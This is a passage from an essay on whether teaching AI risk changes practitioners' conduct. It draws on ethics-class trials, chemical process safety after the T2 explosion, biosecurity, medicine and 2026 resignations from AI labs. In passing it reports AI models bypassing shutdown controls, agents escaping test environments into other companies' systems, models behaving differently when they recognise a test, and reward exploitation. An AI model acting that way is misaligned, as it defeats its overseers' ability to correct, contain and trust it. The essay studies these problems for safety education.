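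Knowledge, attitude and conduct need separate tests. Suppose a module teaches that a program can exploit a badly chosen reward. An exam question would show whether students can explain the problem, and a questionnaire would show whether they think it important. To test conduct, a lecturer could hide a faulty reward in an assignment for another course six months later and count how many students report it unprompted.

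One controlled experiment suggests that reminders of ethical principles do little by themselves. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 11 short ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and told some participants to consider the ACM's code of ethics when deciding. This instruction had no observable effect on their answers. However, reading a code involves much less teaching than taking a class, and people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas may not match how they would act.

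### A class on eating meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) report a trial that comes much closer to measuring what students do. They divided 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read an article on the ethics of eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. The other did the same with an article on giving to charity. Students in both groups could also watch a related video.

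The researchers later asked students for their opinions and obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts, from before and after the class, for 495 of them.

| | Meat class | Charity class |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed afterwards that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |
| Larger purchases that contained meat, before | 52% | 52% |
| Larger purchases that contained meat, after | 45% | 52% |

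Stated opinion differed between the groups by 14 percentage points and meat purchases by 7, so about an hour of teaching affected conduct as well as attitudes. The comparison with the charity class makes the result convincing, because if the restaurant had improved its vegetarian food that month, both groups should have bought less meat.

The effect was surprising, partly because of Schwitzgebel's earlier work with Joshua Rust. They had found that ethicists condemned eating meat far more often than professors in other departments did, but were not clearly less likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal. Many philosophers had therefore expected the class to have no effect on purchases.

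Later studies support the finding. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran a second study with 730 students, in which everyone read the argument against eating meat and half also watched a video of factory farms. Meat purchases fell again, although this study had no comparison group that skipped the reading. Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante randomly assigned students at a different college to a talk about the effects of meat on health and the climate. Those who heard it bought less meat, and the effect showed no sign of fading over three years.

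These trials show that a short class can change conduct, which no study of AI teaching has shown, but they don't establish that a class on AI risk would do the same. A student who decides to avoid meat can act on it at lunch, alone and with little sacrifice, and she gets another chance the next day. An engineer who decides that her company should test its models more carefully needs her manager's agreement and may have to delay a product. The meat class also argued for a particular conclusion, and a lecturer who gave equal time to both sides might see a smaller change, or none.

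### What engineers and economists may learn by accident

Courses can also change students' attitudes unintentionally. Cech (2014), in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, followed more than 300 engineering students at four US colleges from their first year until about 18 months after graduation. She asked how important they found things such as professional and ethical responsibilities and understanding the consequences of technology. By the end of their degrees, they cared less about public welfare than when they started.

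Cech attributes this to a culture that treats social questions as separate from "real" engineering and less important. Students learn to reduce a problem to its technical part, but nobody teaches them when to consider the rest of it again. The textbooks that give students a fixed loss function could have the same effect, although no one has measured it.

Cech followed the same students over time, so the decline in their concern can't be explained by less caring students choosing engineering. But students in every subject may become less idealistic between 18 and 23. To test this, Cech would have needed to follow a similar group in another subject, such as biology, and see whether their concern fell as fast.

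Economists have argued for decades about a similar question, whether studying economics makes people less cooperative. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) had students play a prisoner's dilemma for money. In this two-player game, each player earns more by betraying, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. Economics students betrayed their partner about 60% of the time, and other students about 39%.

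The gap alone can't show that studying economics made students selfish, so Frank and colleagues also looked for changes over time. They asked students at the start and end of a term whether they would, for example, return a lost envelope of cash. Students became more cynical in a course whose lecturer specialised in game theory than in one taught by a specialist in economic development. In the prisoner's dilemma, students in other subjects cooperated more as they neared graduation, but economics students hardly did.

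Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) replied in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* that people may behave differently outside games. They left stamped, addressed envelopes containing $10 in university classrooms. Students in economics classes returned 56% of them, compared with 31% in other classes. The experiment was small, but its result was the opposite of what the games had suggested.

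Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, used a much larger set of real decisions, made each term by University of Zurich students who could choose to pay a small amount into two funds for needy students. Economics and business students gave less often, but the difference existed before their first lecture, and studying didn't widen it. More recently, Girardi, Mamunuru, Halliday and Bowles compared students before and after intermediate economics courses with students taking other subjects, and found no clear effect on selfishness.

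Selection probably explains more of the gap between economists and others than teaching does, which is a reason to be careful with the conjecture about loss functions. If several years of studying models of self-interested agents don't make economics students noticeably more selfish, a term of minimising a given loss may not make machine learning students careless about objectives. But selfishness is part of a person's character, and the habit of asking where an objective came from is closer to a professional skill, which courses ought to be better at changing.

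### The missing trial

A university could test the effect of teaching AI risk in a core course that is already split into sections. Half the sections, chosen at random, would spend a week on catastrophic risk, including the sceptics' arguments. The others would spend the week on another AI topic, such as medical uses, just as half the philosophy students discussed charity. Students wouldn't choose which version they took, so there would be no selection effect.

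Researchers would test students' knowledge, beliefs and conduct before the course and again a year later. They would need to present the later survey as one about AI in general, and preferably have someone other than the lecturer send it, so students wouldn't guess which answers the researchers wanted. The assignment with a hidden flaw could serve as the test of conduct.

The trial would have to be large. A reasonable target is to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. On Field's five-point scale, where the standard deviation was about 1.19, that is about a quarter of a point. The usual formula for the number of students in each arm (the group that gets the risk week, or the group that doesn't) is:

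n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With d = 0.2:

n = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392

The trial needs about 390 students in each arm, or 780 altogether. At 46 students a term, the course at Bothell would take 17 terms to enroll that many.

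Even this is too few, because answers from students in the same section aren't independent. The students share a teaching assistant, hear the same questions and talk to each other. To allow for this, researchers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of students measured per section and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between sections. Some students will also ignore the second survey. The table assumes sections of 30 and shows how many students each arm would have to enrol.

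| ρ | Everyone answers after a year | 58% answer, as in the Melbourne study |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | 680 |
| 0.02 | 620 | 900 |
| 0.05 | 960 | 1,230 |

Each arm needs 30 sections at the more realistic response rate in the middle row. Few universities have a core AI course that big, so several would probably have to run the trial together. The initial survey would reduce the number of students needed, because researchers could adjust for what each student believed at the start. If answers a year apart correlate at 0.7, the number falls from 390 to about 200 per arm, before allowing for clustering and missing answers.

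People who run safety programmes have objected to randomising admission. In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that very capable AI may be only a few years away, so every cohort matters, and that assigning weaker fellows to the best mentors would waste the mentors' time. These are serious objections to a lottery for a research fellowship, but they are much weaker against randomising the content of a core course, where nobody loses a place and half the students just hear about medical AI instead.

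A one-year follow-up may be too short to show how students behave at work. Many on a second-year course would still be at university, so researchers could record which electives and thesis topics they chose, but not what they did when a test result looked wrong shortly before a release. To learn that, researchers would need permission to contact the same people three or four years later, and they should ask for it on the first day of the course.

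## What happened when other professions changed their teaching

Chemical engineering, biology and medicine have all added teaching about serious hazards, often after something went wrong. Their experience covers more of the steps between what is taught and a profession's safety culture than any study of AI courses does. But it is harder to interpret than a trial, because laws and reporting rules often changed in the same years as the courses.

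### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

On 19 December 2007, a chemical reactor burst at T2 Laboratories, a company of 12 people in Jacksonville, Florida. The explosion killed four of them, including one of the two owners, and injured 32 others, most of whom worked at neighbouring businesses. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) estimates that the explosion was as powerful as 1,400 pounds of TNT.

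T2 was making its 175th batch of a petrol additive. In the first step, sodium metal reacted with another ingredient at about 177°C and gave off heat. Cooling water was supposed to carry the heat away, but the cooling failed that day. Above about 199°C, the sodium could also react with the solvent, far more violently. When the investigators recreated this second reaction in a laboratory, the temperature rose by 1,300°C per minute and the test container burst.

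The owners probably didn't know about the second reaction. One of them, a chemist, had tested the process in a one-litre glass vessel, but never above 193°C, about six degrees below the point where the second reaction became a danger. The small vessel also gave a misleading idea of how much cooling the process needed, because it sometimes had to be heated and never had to be cooled.

A full-sized reactor behaves differently because the whole volume of the mixture produces heat, while the heat escapes through the walls. T2's reactor held about 9,300 litres. If it had the same shape as the glass vessel, it was wider and taller by a factor of:

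∛9,300 ≈ 21

Each litre of mixture then had only about one twenty-first as much wall through which to lose heat.

The reactor's emergency vent was a disc that would burst at 400 pounds per square inch. The owners had sized it for normal operation. According to the investigators, no vent set to open at that pressure, whatever its size, was likely to save the reactor once the second reaction had begun. A disc that burst at 75 pounds would probably have released the pressure during the first reaction.

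### What the owners had not learned

The Chemical Safety Board concluded that the root cause was T2's failure to recognise the hazard of a runaway reaction. Both owners had bachelor's degrees and had worked in the chemical industry, but neither had worked with reactive processes. One of them, a chemical engineer, sat on a board that advised his university on its chemical engineering curriculum. Most such curricula did not specifically cover reactive hazards, and accreditation did not require them to.

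The board made three recommendations, all about education. It asked the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) and ABET, the accreditor, to work together to add reactive hazards to the requirements for bachelor's degrees. It also asked AIChE to promote its safety certificate to students.

Lack of education is only part of the explanation. Three of T2's first ten batches had overheated unexpectedly, but the company kept adjusting the recipe instead of stopping to find out why. A consultant recommended a formal hazard study, but the investigators found no evidence that T2 did one. The company later made its batches a third larger, and it ran parts of the cooling system until they broke. A class on runaway reactions might have helped the owners understand these warnings, but they would still have had to halt their main business while they investigated.

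### Seven words in the accreditation criteria

ABET approved a change to its accreditation requirements in October 2011, according to a Chemical Safety Board statement that ILPI republished. The change covered all chemical process hazards, which was more than the board had asked for. *Process Safety in the Classroom* records that the new requirement took effect in the 2012–13 evaluations.

ABET's *2026-2027 Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* require a chemical engineering degree to teach students to apply science when they design, analyse and control chemical processes, "including the hazards associated with these processes". They don't set a number of hours or require a separate course. ABET's *Proposed Program Criteria for Chemical, Biochemical, Biomolecular* (2025) would keep the same wording.

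Departments already had teaching materials to draw on when the accreditation rule came, 27 years after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, where a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. Ford, Dahm and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education*, trace how these materials developed. Industry set up a centre for process safety in 1985, a textbook suitable for undergraduates appeared in 1990, and a programme of ready-made teaching modules began in 1992.

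Ford and colleagues also surveyed departments in 2023 and compared their results with earlier surveys.

| Survey | Departments that replied | Required safety course | Elective safety course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 102 | 21% | 24% |
| 2012 | 106 | 27% | 23% |
| 2014 | 81 | 37% | 9% |
| 2023 | 95 | About 44% | – |

The Chemical Safety Board gives a much lower figure for 2006, saying that 11% of 180 departments required a course. Both figures probably come from the same survey, in which about 21 departments required one. That is 21% of the departments that replied but only about 12% of all those contacted. The lower figure is the result of counting every department that didn't reply as not requiring a course.

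Required courses spread fastest between 2012 and 2014, just after the new rule took effect, so the rule may well have helped. But they were already spreading before then, and different departments answered each survey. Elective courses became less common over the same two years, which suggests that some departments made an existing elective required. That change would still matter, because a required course reaches students who would not have chosen it.

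### A separate course or a topic in every course

In 2023, another 46% of departments taught process safety only by spreading it through other courses. CS2023 recommends something similar for the social effects of AI. According to Ford and colleagues, these departments were less likely than those with a required course to expect students to know anything about a given safety skill, and when they did, they tended to expect a lower level.

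This could mean that a topic gets less attention when no single lecturer is responsible for it. However, the two groups of departments also differed in who answered the questionnaire. In departments with a required course, 36 of 42 respondents taught process safety themselves, compared with only 12 of 44 in departments that spread the subject across courses. Some of the other 32 may not have known what their colleagues taught. Departments that care more about safety may also be more likely to create a course for it.

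The lecturers' complaints would be familiar to anyone trying to add AI risk to a computing degree. Many said their programmes had no room for the subject, and one department was under pressure to cut about 15 credits. Others said academics had little industrial experience and were reluctant to teach it, and one admitted that most students found it "boring". Another doubted that a university could teach plant safety realistically, because students learn to run a plant only by working in one.

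Ford and colleagues measured what departments taught and expected students to learn. They did not test the students or follow them into their jobs. In a 2021 survey of readers of an industry magazine, 77% felt that their degree had not taught them enough about process safety, but the readers included people who had graduated decades before the rule changed.

### Whether accidents fell

Accident figures can't show whether the new teaching worked. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) cites a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finding that annual accidents at the sites the agency regulates fell by more than half between 2004 and 2017. But that period begins eight years before the accreditation rule took effect. If engineers work for 40 years and each graduating class is the same size, the five classes of 2013 to 2017 made up only an eighth of the profession in 2017.

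More recent figures conflict. Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* reports a nonprofit's count of accidental releases, which rose from 83 in 2021 to 131 in 2025. The EPA says releases at regulated sites fell significantly between 2014 and 2023. The two sets of figures cover different periods and different sites. T2 would not have appeared in the EPA's figures, because it did not use or make any of the chemicals the programme covers.

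Even complete records might not reveal a real benefit. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* gives averages that add up to about 98 accidents a year at regulated sites between 2016 and 2020. Suppose that the new teaching made engineers a fifth less likely to cause an accident and that an eighth of engineers had received it. The expected fall would be:

98 × 1/8 × 1/5 ≈ 2.5 accidents a year

Chance alone can move a yearly total of 98 up or down by 20. The records are also incomplete. After a Philadelphia refinery exploded in 2019, its operator removed the process from the programme before the next report was due, so the accident never entered the database.

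Regulation changed over the same decades. The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) describes safety rules that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1992 and the EPA in 1996. The EPA revised its rules in 2017, 2019 and 2024, and in 2026 proposed to relax some of them. The rules require companies to analyse hazards and train their operators, regardless of what their engineers learned at university. The number of regulated sites has also fallen, which would reduce accidents even if no site became safer.

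Teaching and regulation are easier to separate for reactive chemicals like T2's, because the teaching changed while the regulation mostly stayed the same. In 2002, the Chemical Safety Board found that more than half of 167 serious reactive accidents involved chemicals that OSHA and EPA rules didn't cover, and it asked both agencies to extend the rules. It repeated the request after a 2020 explosion at Optima Belle, a chemical company in West Virginia. According to AIHA (2023), the board concluded that the rules could have prevented the explosion if they had covered the chemical involved. The board evidently didn't regard education as a substitute for regulation, though one accident doesn't show that the new teaching failed.

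### Biologists and the weapons convention

Biologists face a different danger, that someone will deliberately use their research to cause harm. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and production of biological weapons. For decades, few biology degrees covered it in much detail.

Two events in 2001 drew attention to the possible misuse of biological research. Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice added a gene to the mousepox virus, and the altered virus killed mice that should have been resistant. Later that year, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, so expertise did not guarantee safe conduct. In 2004, the US National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research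 in an Age of Terrorism* recommended that scientific societies educate researchers about how their work could be misused.

Brian Rappert, a sociologist, and Malcolm Dando, a specialist in biological arms control, began running seminars for working life scientists at about that time. They presented cases such as the mousepox experiment and asked what the researchers should have done. Over several years they reached thousands of people in more than a dozen countries. They found little sign that participants saw biological weapons as a substantial threat, thought research like their own contributed to that threat, or knew about the Biological Weapons Convention. These were impressions from group discussions with whoever came, so they don't give a reliable estimate of how common such views were among life scientists.

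Degree courses did little to fill the gap. Giulio Mancini and James Revill surveyed European universities for *Fostering the Biosecurity Norm* (2008) and found that only three of 57 offered a specific biosecurity module, which was optional in each case. Dando and colleagues at the University of Bradford then produced free teaching materials and, later, exercises in which teams of scientists work through cases.

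Evaluations of this kind of teaching usually rely on questionnaires before and after a session. These can show that people have heard of the convention or feel more responsible, but not that an attack has become less likely, because attacks are too rare for anyone to compare rates. A better test would be whether researchers later redesign a risky experiment or ask for advice before publishing it.

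In a 2009 survey of US life scientists by the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, about 15% said they had changed something in their work because of worries about misuse, such as avoiding a project or a collaboration. Most of the people invited did not reply, and the survey could not show whether a course had prompted the changes.

Legal requirements grew as well. The United States tightened its controls on dangerous pathogens after the anthrax attacks, and in 2014 it told research institutions that receive federal funding to review certain experiments and train the people who conduct them. A biologist who consults a review committee today may be doing so because of what they were taught or because the rules require it.

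Knowing about the risk also didn't produce agreement. In 2011, two research groups made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Biologists who understood the danger argued about whether the work would help prevent a pandemic or cause one. Better teaching could have brought more people into that argument without settling it.

### Patient safety

Medicine has better evidence on how teaching affects conduct. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (1999) estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 US hospital patients a year. Medical schools and hospitals then taught more about how errors happen and how to prevent them.

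Wong, Etchells and colleagues (2010) reviewed 41 such curricula in *Teaching Quality Improvement and Patient Safety to Trainees*. Trainees generally liked the courses, and most courses that tested knowledge reported an improvement. Thirteen of the 41 led to changes in how a hospital or clinic delivered care, and seven significantly improved the aspect of care they had targeted. Better care should improve patients' health, but showing that it did would require further evidence.

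In many of these courses, trainees carried out an improvement project at their workplace. The change in care was therefore often part of the assignment, so it is weaker evidence of what trainees did in their next job. Hospitals were also adopting error-reporting systems, checklists and limits on trainees' working hours in those years. Any of these could have reduced deaths across a whole hospital, so the narrower measures are better evidence about teaching.

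### How far the comparison with AI holds

The table compares conditions that could help teaching change practice. The AI column refers to catastrophic risk.

| | Chemical engineering | Life sciences | Medicine | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do experts agree on the hazard? | Mostly | On weapons, but not on which research is too risky | Mostly | No |
| Is there a known safe practice? | Yes, for many processes | For handling pathogens, less so for misuse | For many errors | Only in part |
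| Do degree rules cover it? | Yes | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
| Do practitioners need a licence? | Some do | Generally not | Yes, for doctors | Generally not |
| Is the harm frequent enough to count? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Agreement about the hazard made the chemical engineers' reform much simpler. After T2, nobody seriously disputed that runaway reactions kill people, and the investigators could reproduce one in a container smaller than a teacup. Researchers can show that an AI model sometimes bypasses its shutdown controls, but they can't test the theory of catastrophic risk by causing a small catastrophe in a laboratory. The forecasters who debated AI risk for eight weeks still disagreed widely at the end. An accreditor that required departments to teach one of their views would be taking sides, but it could require departments to teach the arguments and the evidence.

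Chemical engineers also had a definite procedure to teach. A student can learn to test how a mixture behaves when it overheats, then calculate the size of vent it needs. Machine learning does not yet have an equivalent procedure for keeping control of a system much more capable than its operators. The comparison works better for narrower problems. For example, a class can build an agent with a faulty reward, watch it go wrong and fix it, much as medical trainees learn from a project on their own ward.

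Biology is the closer match to machine learning when the concern is misuse. A machine learning researcher who publishes a powerful model and a biologist who publishes a dangerous experiment both have to think about how strangers might misuse their work. Neither can rely on a standard calculation, and both may work for years without seeing any harm.

Accident investigations have helped as well. The Chemical Safety Board publishes videos of the accidents it investigates, and Ford and colleagues found that 89% of departments with a required safety course used them. Incident reporting therefore provides teaching material, although it also makes the effect of teaching harder to isolate. AI lecturers depend heavily on what companies and researchers choose to publish about their failures.

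The lack of a licence may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Many US chemical engineers work in manufacturing without one, and the change after T2 came through accreditation rather than licensing. ABET's new criteria for AI degrees could include a similar clause about hazards. Chemical plants usually hire their process engineers from chemical engineering degrees, so a rule about those degrees eventually reaches most process engineers. But AI companies also hire physicists, mathematicians and self-taught people, whom the clause would not reach.

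## How far and how fast new teaching could change the field

Even a very good new course would change average opinion in the field slowly, as new graduates enter the field and older practitioners leave.

### The arithmetic of new graduates

Suppose the workforce grows by a fraction g each year and a fraction x of practitioners leave. Employers then have to hire g + x of the workforce each year. If every new hire has studied under the new curriculum, and people with old and new training are equally likely to leave, the newly trained share after t years is:

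1 − e^(−(g + x)t)

Here e is about 2.718. If the field grows by 15% a year and 5% of its practitioners leave each year, newly trained people make up 45.1% of the field after three years and 86.5% after ten.

Not all of those people will have taken a course on AI risk, and the course won't have changed each of them by much. To find the change in the field's average belief, multiply the share by the fraction who enrol and by the course's effect on each student. If 20% enrol and the effect is 0.2 standard deviations:

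- After three years: 0.451 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.018
- After ten years: 0.865 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.035

On Field's five-point scale, ten years of teaching would move the average answer by about 0.04 points, which would almost certainly be too small to show up in surveys. Detecting a change of 0.035 standard deviations would take about 13,000 answers at the start and another 13,000 at the end, while the UCL survey's analysis included 4,260.

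All four inputs are illustrative. No one has measured the true effect, so 0.2 is simply the size that the trial proposed for core courses could detect. Enrolment of 20% is probably high for an elective, because most safety courses have few places. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
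| Elective course, 20% enrol | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Compulsory course, everyone takes it | 0.090 | 0.173 |
| Elective, but the first students graduate after 2 years | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| Elective, and half the effect fades every 3.5 years | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Elective, and students influence their colleagues | 0.026 | 0.049 |

Making the course compulsory matters most, because it multiplies the result by five. It might also change the effect on each student, since people who have to take a course could respond differently from those who choose it.

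The delay between taking the course and graduating reduces the course's effect on the workforce most in the early years. If students take the course two years before they graduate, it has had only one year to affect the workforce by the end of year three. By year ten, the delay reduces the effect by less than a tenth.

The last row assumes that an untrained practitioner's views would shift half as far as the students' did if all their colleagues had taken the course, and proportionally less if fewer had. This raises the total by about 40%. But a graduate who joins a team that never discusses risk may gradually adopt the team's view, which is one way the effect could fade.

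### Who companies hire

The formula treats every new hire as a recent graduate, but large technology companies mostly hire experienced people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies had up to a year's experience, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. When the institute asked its LEAP panel about this in late 2025, the median expert expected the share to stay close to 7% through 2040, and some panellists thought AI would help keep it low.

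If those companies also replaced or added a fifth of their staff each year, but only 7% of the hires were new graduates, these graduates would make up about 3% of staff after three years instead of 45%. The share of staff with the new training would be somewhat higher, because some experienced hires would also be recent graduates. The 7% covers all kinds of staff, and AI teams may hire differently. Still, a new curriculum would probably reach the largest companies later than the field as a whole.

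### What papers and companies reward

A change in belief matters only if people can act on it, and much of what practitioners do depends on what gets their work published or shipped.

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008–09 and half from 2018–19. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. Authors mostly justified their work by its performance, its novelty or how well it generalised. A doctoral student who used these papers as models would have learned that readers don't expect a discussion of risk.

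The written norms have changed since then. In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, and a year later it replaced the statement with a checklist. ICML's 2024 instructions also required an impact statement, but they offered a ready-made version that acknowledged many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Authors can satisfy the rule by pasting in this text, although those who have taken a safety course can write something better.

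Companies have stronger incentives than conferences do. In mid-2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. The New Yorker later reported that the team got 1–2%, according to Tech Brew. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Its researchers already understood the risk and had chosen to work on it, but the computing power they needed went to other projects, so a lack of teaching can't explain what happened.

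Concern about extinction also does not keep people from building AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, said of its staff that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies build AI anyway because of commercial pressure and fear that a less responsible competitor will build it first.

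The second reason can turn concern about advanced AI into a motive to build it faster. An engineer who thinks it could end humanity has more reason to care which company builds it than one who thinks it is harmless. If she trusts her own employer more than its rivals, she might want her employer to build it first. A course that taught only the danger could produce a more worried engineer who works just as fast. To avoid this, the course would also have to cover the race between companies, including how they might agree to slow down together.

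### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In autumn 2026, two employees of leading AI companies publicly resigned over safety. Their cases provide some evidence of what one convinced person can change.

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Announcing his resignation in a post on 8 September, he wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

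If Coxon is right, better teaching might give OpenAI's staff the understanding that Anthropic's already have, but both companies would still be racing. This is one person's impression, and he had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He also told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race may "skip steps in the oversight process".

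He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have started to vest. Few engineers would make that sacrifice, and a class probably can't teach them to.

Coxon's colleagues didn't dispute the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Hubinger and Marks both stayed at Anthropic. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive, agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

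The post had a much larger effect outside the company. Fortune (2026) reports that within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a British member of parliament had proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention, which grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

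It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Many people were already alarmed because AI agents had recently broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI had taken steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents, partly, Nolan reports, in response to the rising concern. The letter fits Amruth Kumar's conjecture that 200 programmers who think about ethics can do more than one ethics officer. Even so, OpenAI started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

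### David Robinson and OpenAI's reply

David Robinson had more opportunity than Coxon to change his employer from within. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned in early October and explained why in The Atlantic.

A safety employee who resigned from OpenAI blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection to OpenAI's habit of releasing a system, finding problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as systems become more capable. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices,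 but he thought the company rushed from one launch to the next and left them too little room to be careful.

Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power stations, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don’t know how – but other people do," he wrote. This is partly a recommendation to train managers and whole organisations, since a graduate can't add a second layer of backup to a company that doesn't want one.

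OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. A spokesperson also said the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports this reply and adds that OpenAI had shelved the launch of a new Astra model that week, after it failed the company's own safety tests.

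The cancelled launch contrasts with Robinson's resignation. It came before his essay, so the essay can't have caused it. The model failed OpenAI's test, and the company gave up a product it wanted to sell. Robinson's 12 reports had apparently not given him enough influence to get the care he thought necessary. Staff who can recognise danger may achieve more when a release depends on what they find.

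Resignations are a biased sample, however. An engineer who persuades her manager to delay a launch has no reason to quit or to write about it in a magazine, so cases like hers could be common but unreported. The two resignations show that an employee's convictions can fail to change a company, but not how often this happens.

### A teacher asks his students to leave

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that the public doesn't have. But he argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model.

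Bengio also describes his own change of mind. For a long time he played down colleagues' warnings, and he now calls this "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. When ChatGPT came out, he realised that the field was much further along than he had assumed. Hearing the arguments years earlier had not been enough to persuade him, but it may have prepared him to see what ChatGPT meant. If so, a course might have little visible effect when it ends and more later, when something happens that students learned to expect.

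His letter quotes Coxon as saying that other worried people stay because they have "accepted that the whole race is happening" and try to make their own part of the work as safe as they can. A new employee with the same worries could easily adopt the same attitude.

If many worried people took Bengio's advice, those who remained would be less worried on average. Suppose concern at a company follows a bell curve and the most worried tenth of the staff resign. Average concern among the rest falls by about 0.2 standard deviations, slightly more than ten years of compulsory teaching would add in the model. The company might also lose the people most likely to notice a problem.

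Bengio could reply that those people would do more good elsewhere. Skilled staff are hard to replace, so their departure might slow the company down. They could also join groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, so he has an interest in recruiting them. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. Whether leaving helps depends on what each person could have changed by staying, and no one has measured that for either group.

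### Why small numbers of people could matter

The best argument for teaching is that it could help supply people who know the subject, whatever the field's average opinion. A safety team, an incident investigation or a new regulator may need only a few dozen of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that the field starts with the roughly 100,000 people who received the UCL survey. If it grew at the rate used above and a fifth of new practitioners took a safety elective, about 14,000 would have taken it after three years. If one in 200 of them moved into safety work because of it, that would add about 70 researchers, enough to staff several teams. The average opinion of the whole field would have moved by only 0.018 standard deviations, too little for any survey to detect.

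A small average effect can also produce a larger change in the number of people who are highly concerned. If concern follows a bell curve, about one person in 44 is more than two standard deviations above the average. If a course raises everyone's concern by 0.2 standard deviations, about one in 28 passes that threshold. If people change careers only when they are that concerned, the course increases the number who do so by more than half. This calculation assumes that the course affects everyone equally, but the varied reactions of Barak's students at Harvard suggest that it doesn't.

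Shared vocabulary is a more ordinary benefit of teaching. Coxon told Axios that models recognising tests is now "a daily fact" of working with them. Suppose an engineer notices that a model behaves well whenever its instructions look like a test. If she has studied the problem, she can describe it in terms her colleagues understand, and they can look for earlier cases. Most of the experts in Field's survey had never heard of scalable oversight or had only heard of it, so many teams probably have to explain such ideas from the beginning.

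Training could also help staff recognise a hazard that looks like a minor fault. An agent that escapes its test environment may still complete its task and get a good score, and a busy engineer might record a success and move on. An engineer who has studied faulty rewards has a reason to ask how the agent got the score. The owners of T2 Laboratories continued production after several unexpected overheatings, and some AI teams may similarly be continuing their work after strange results.

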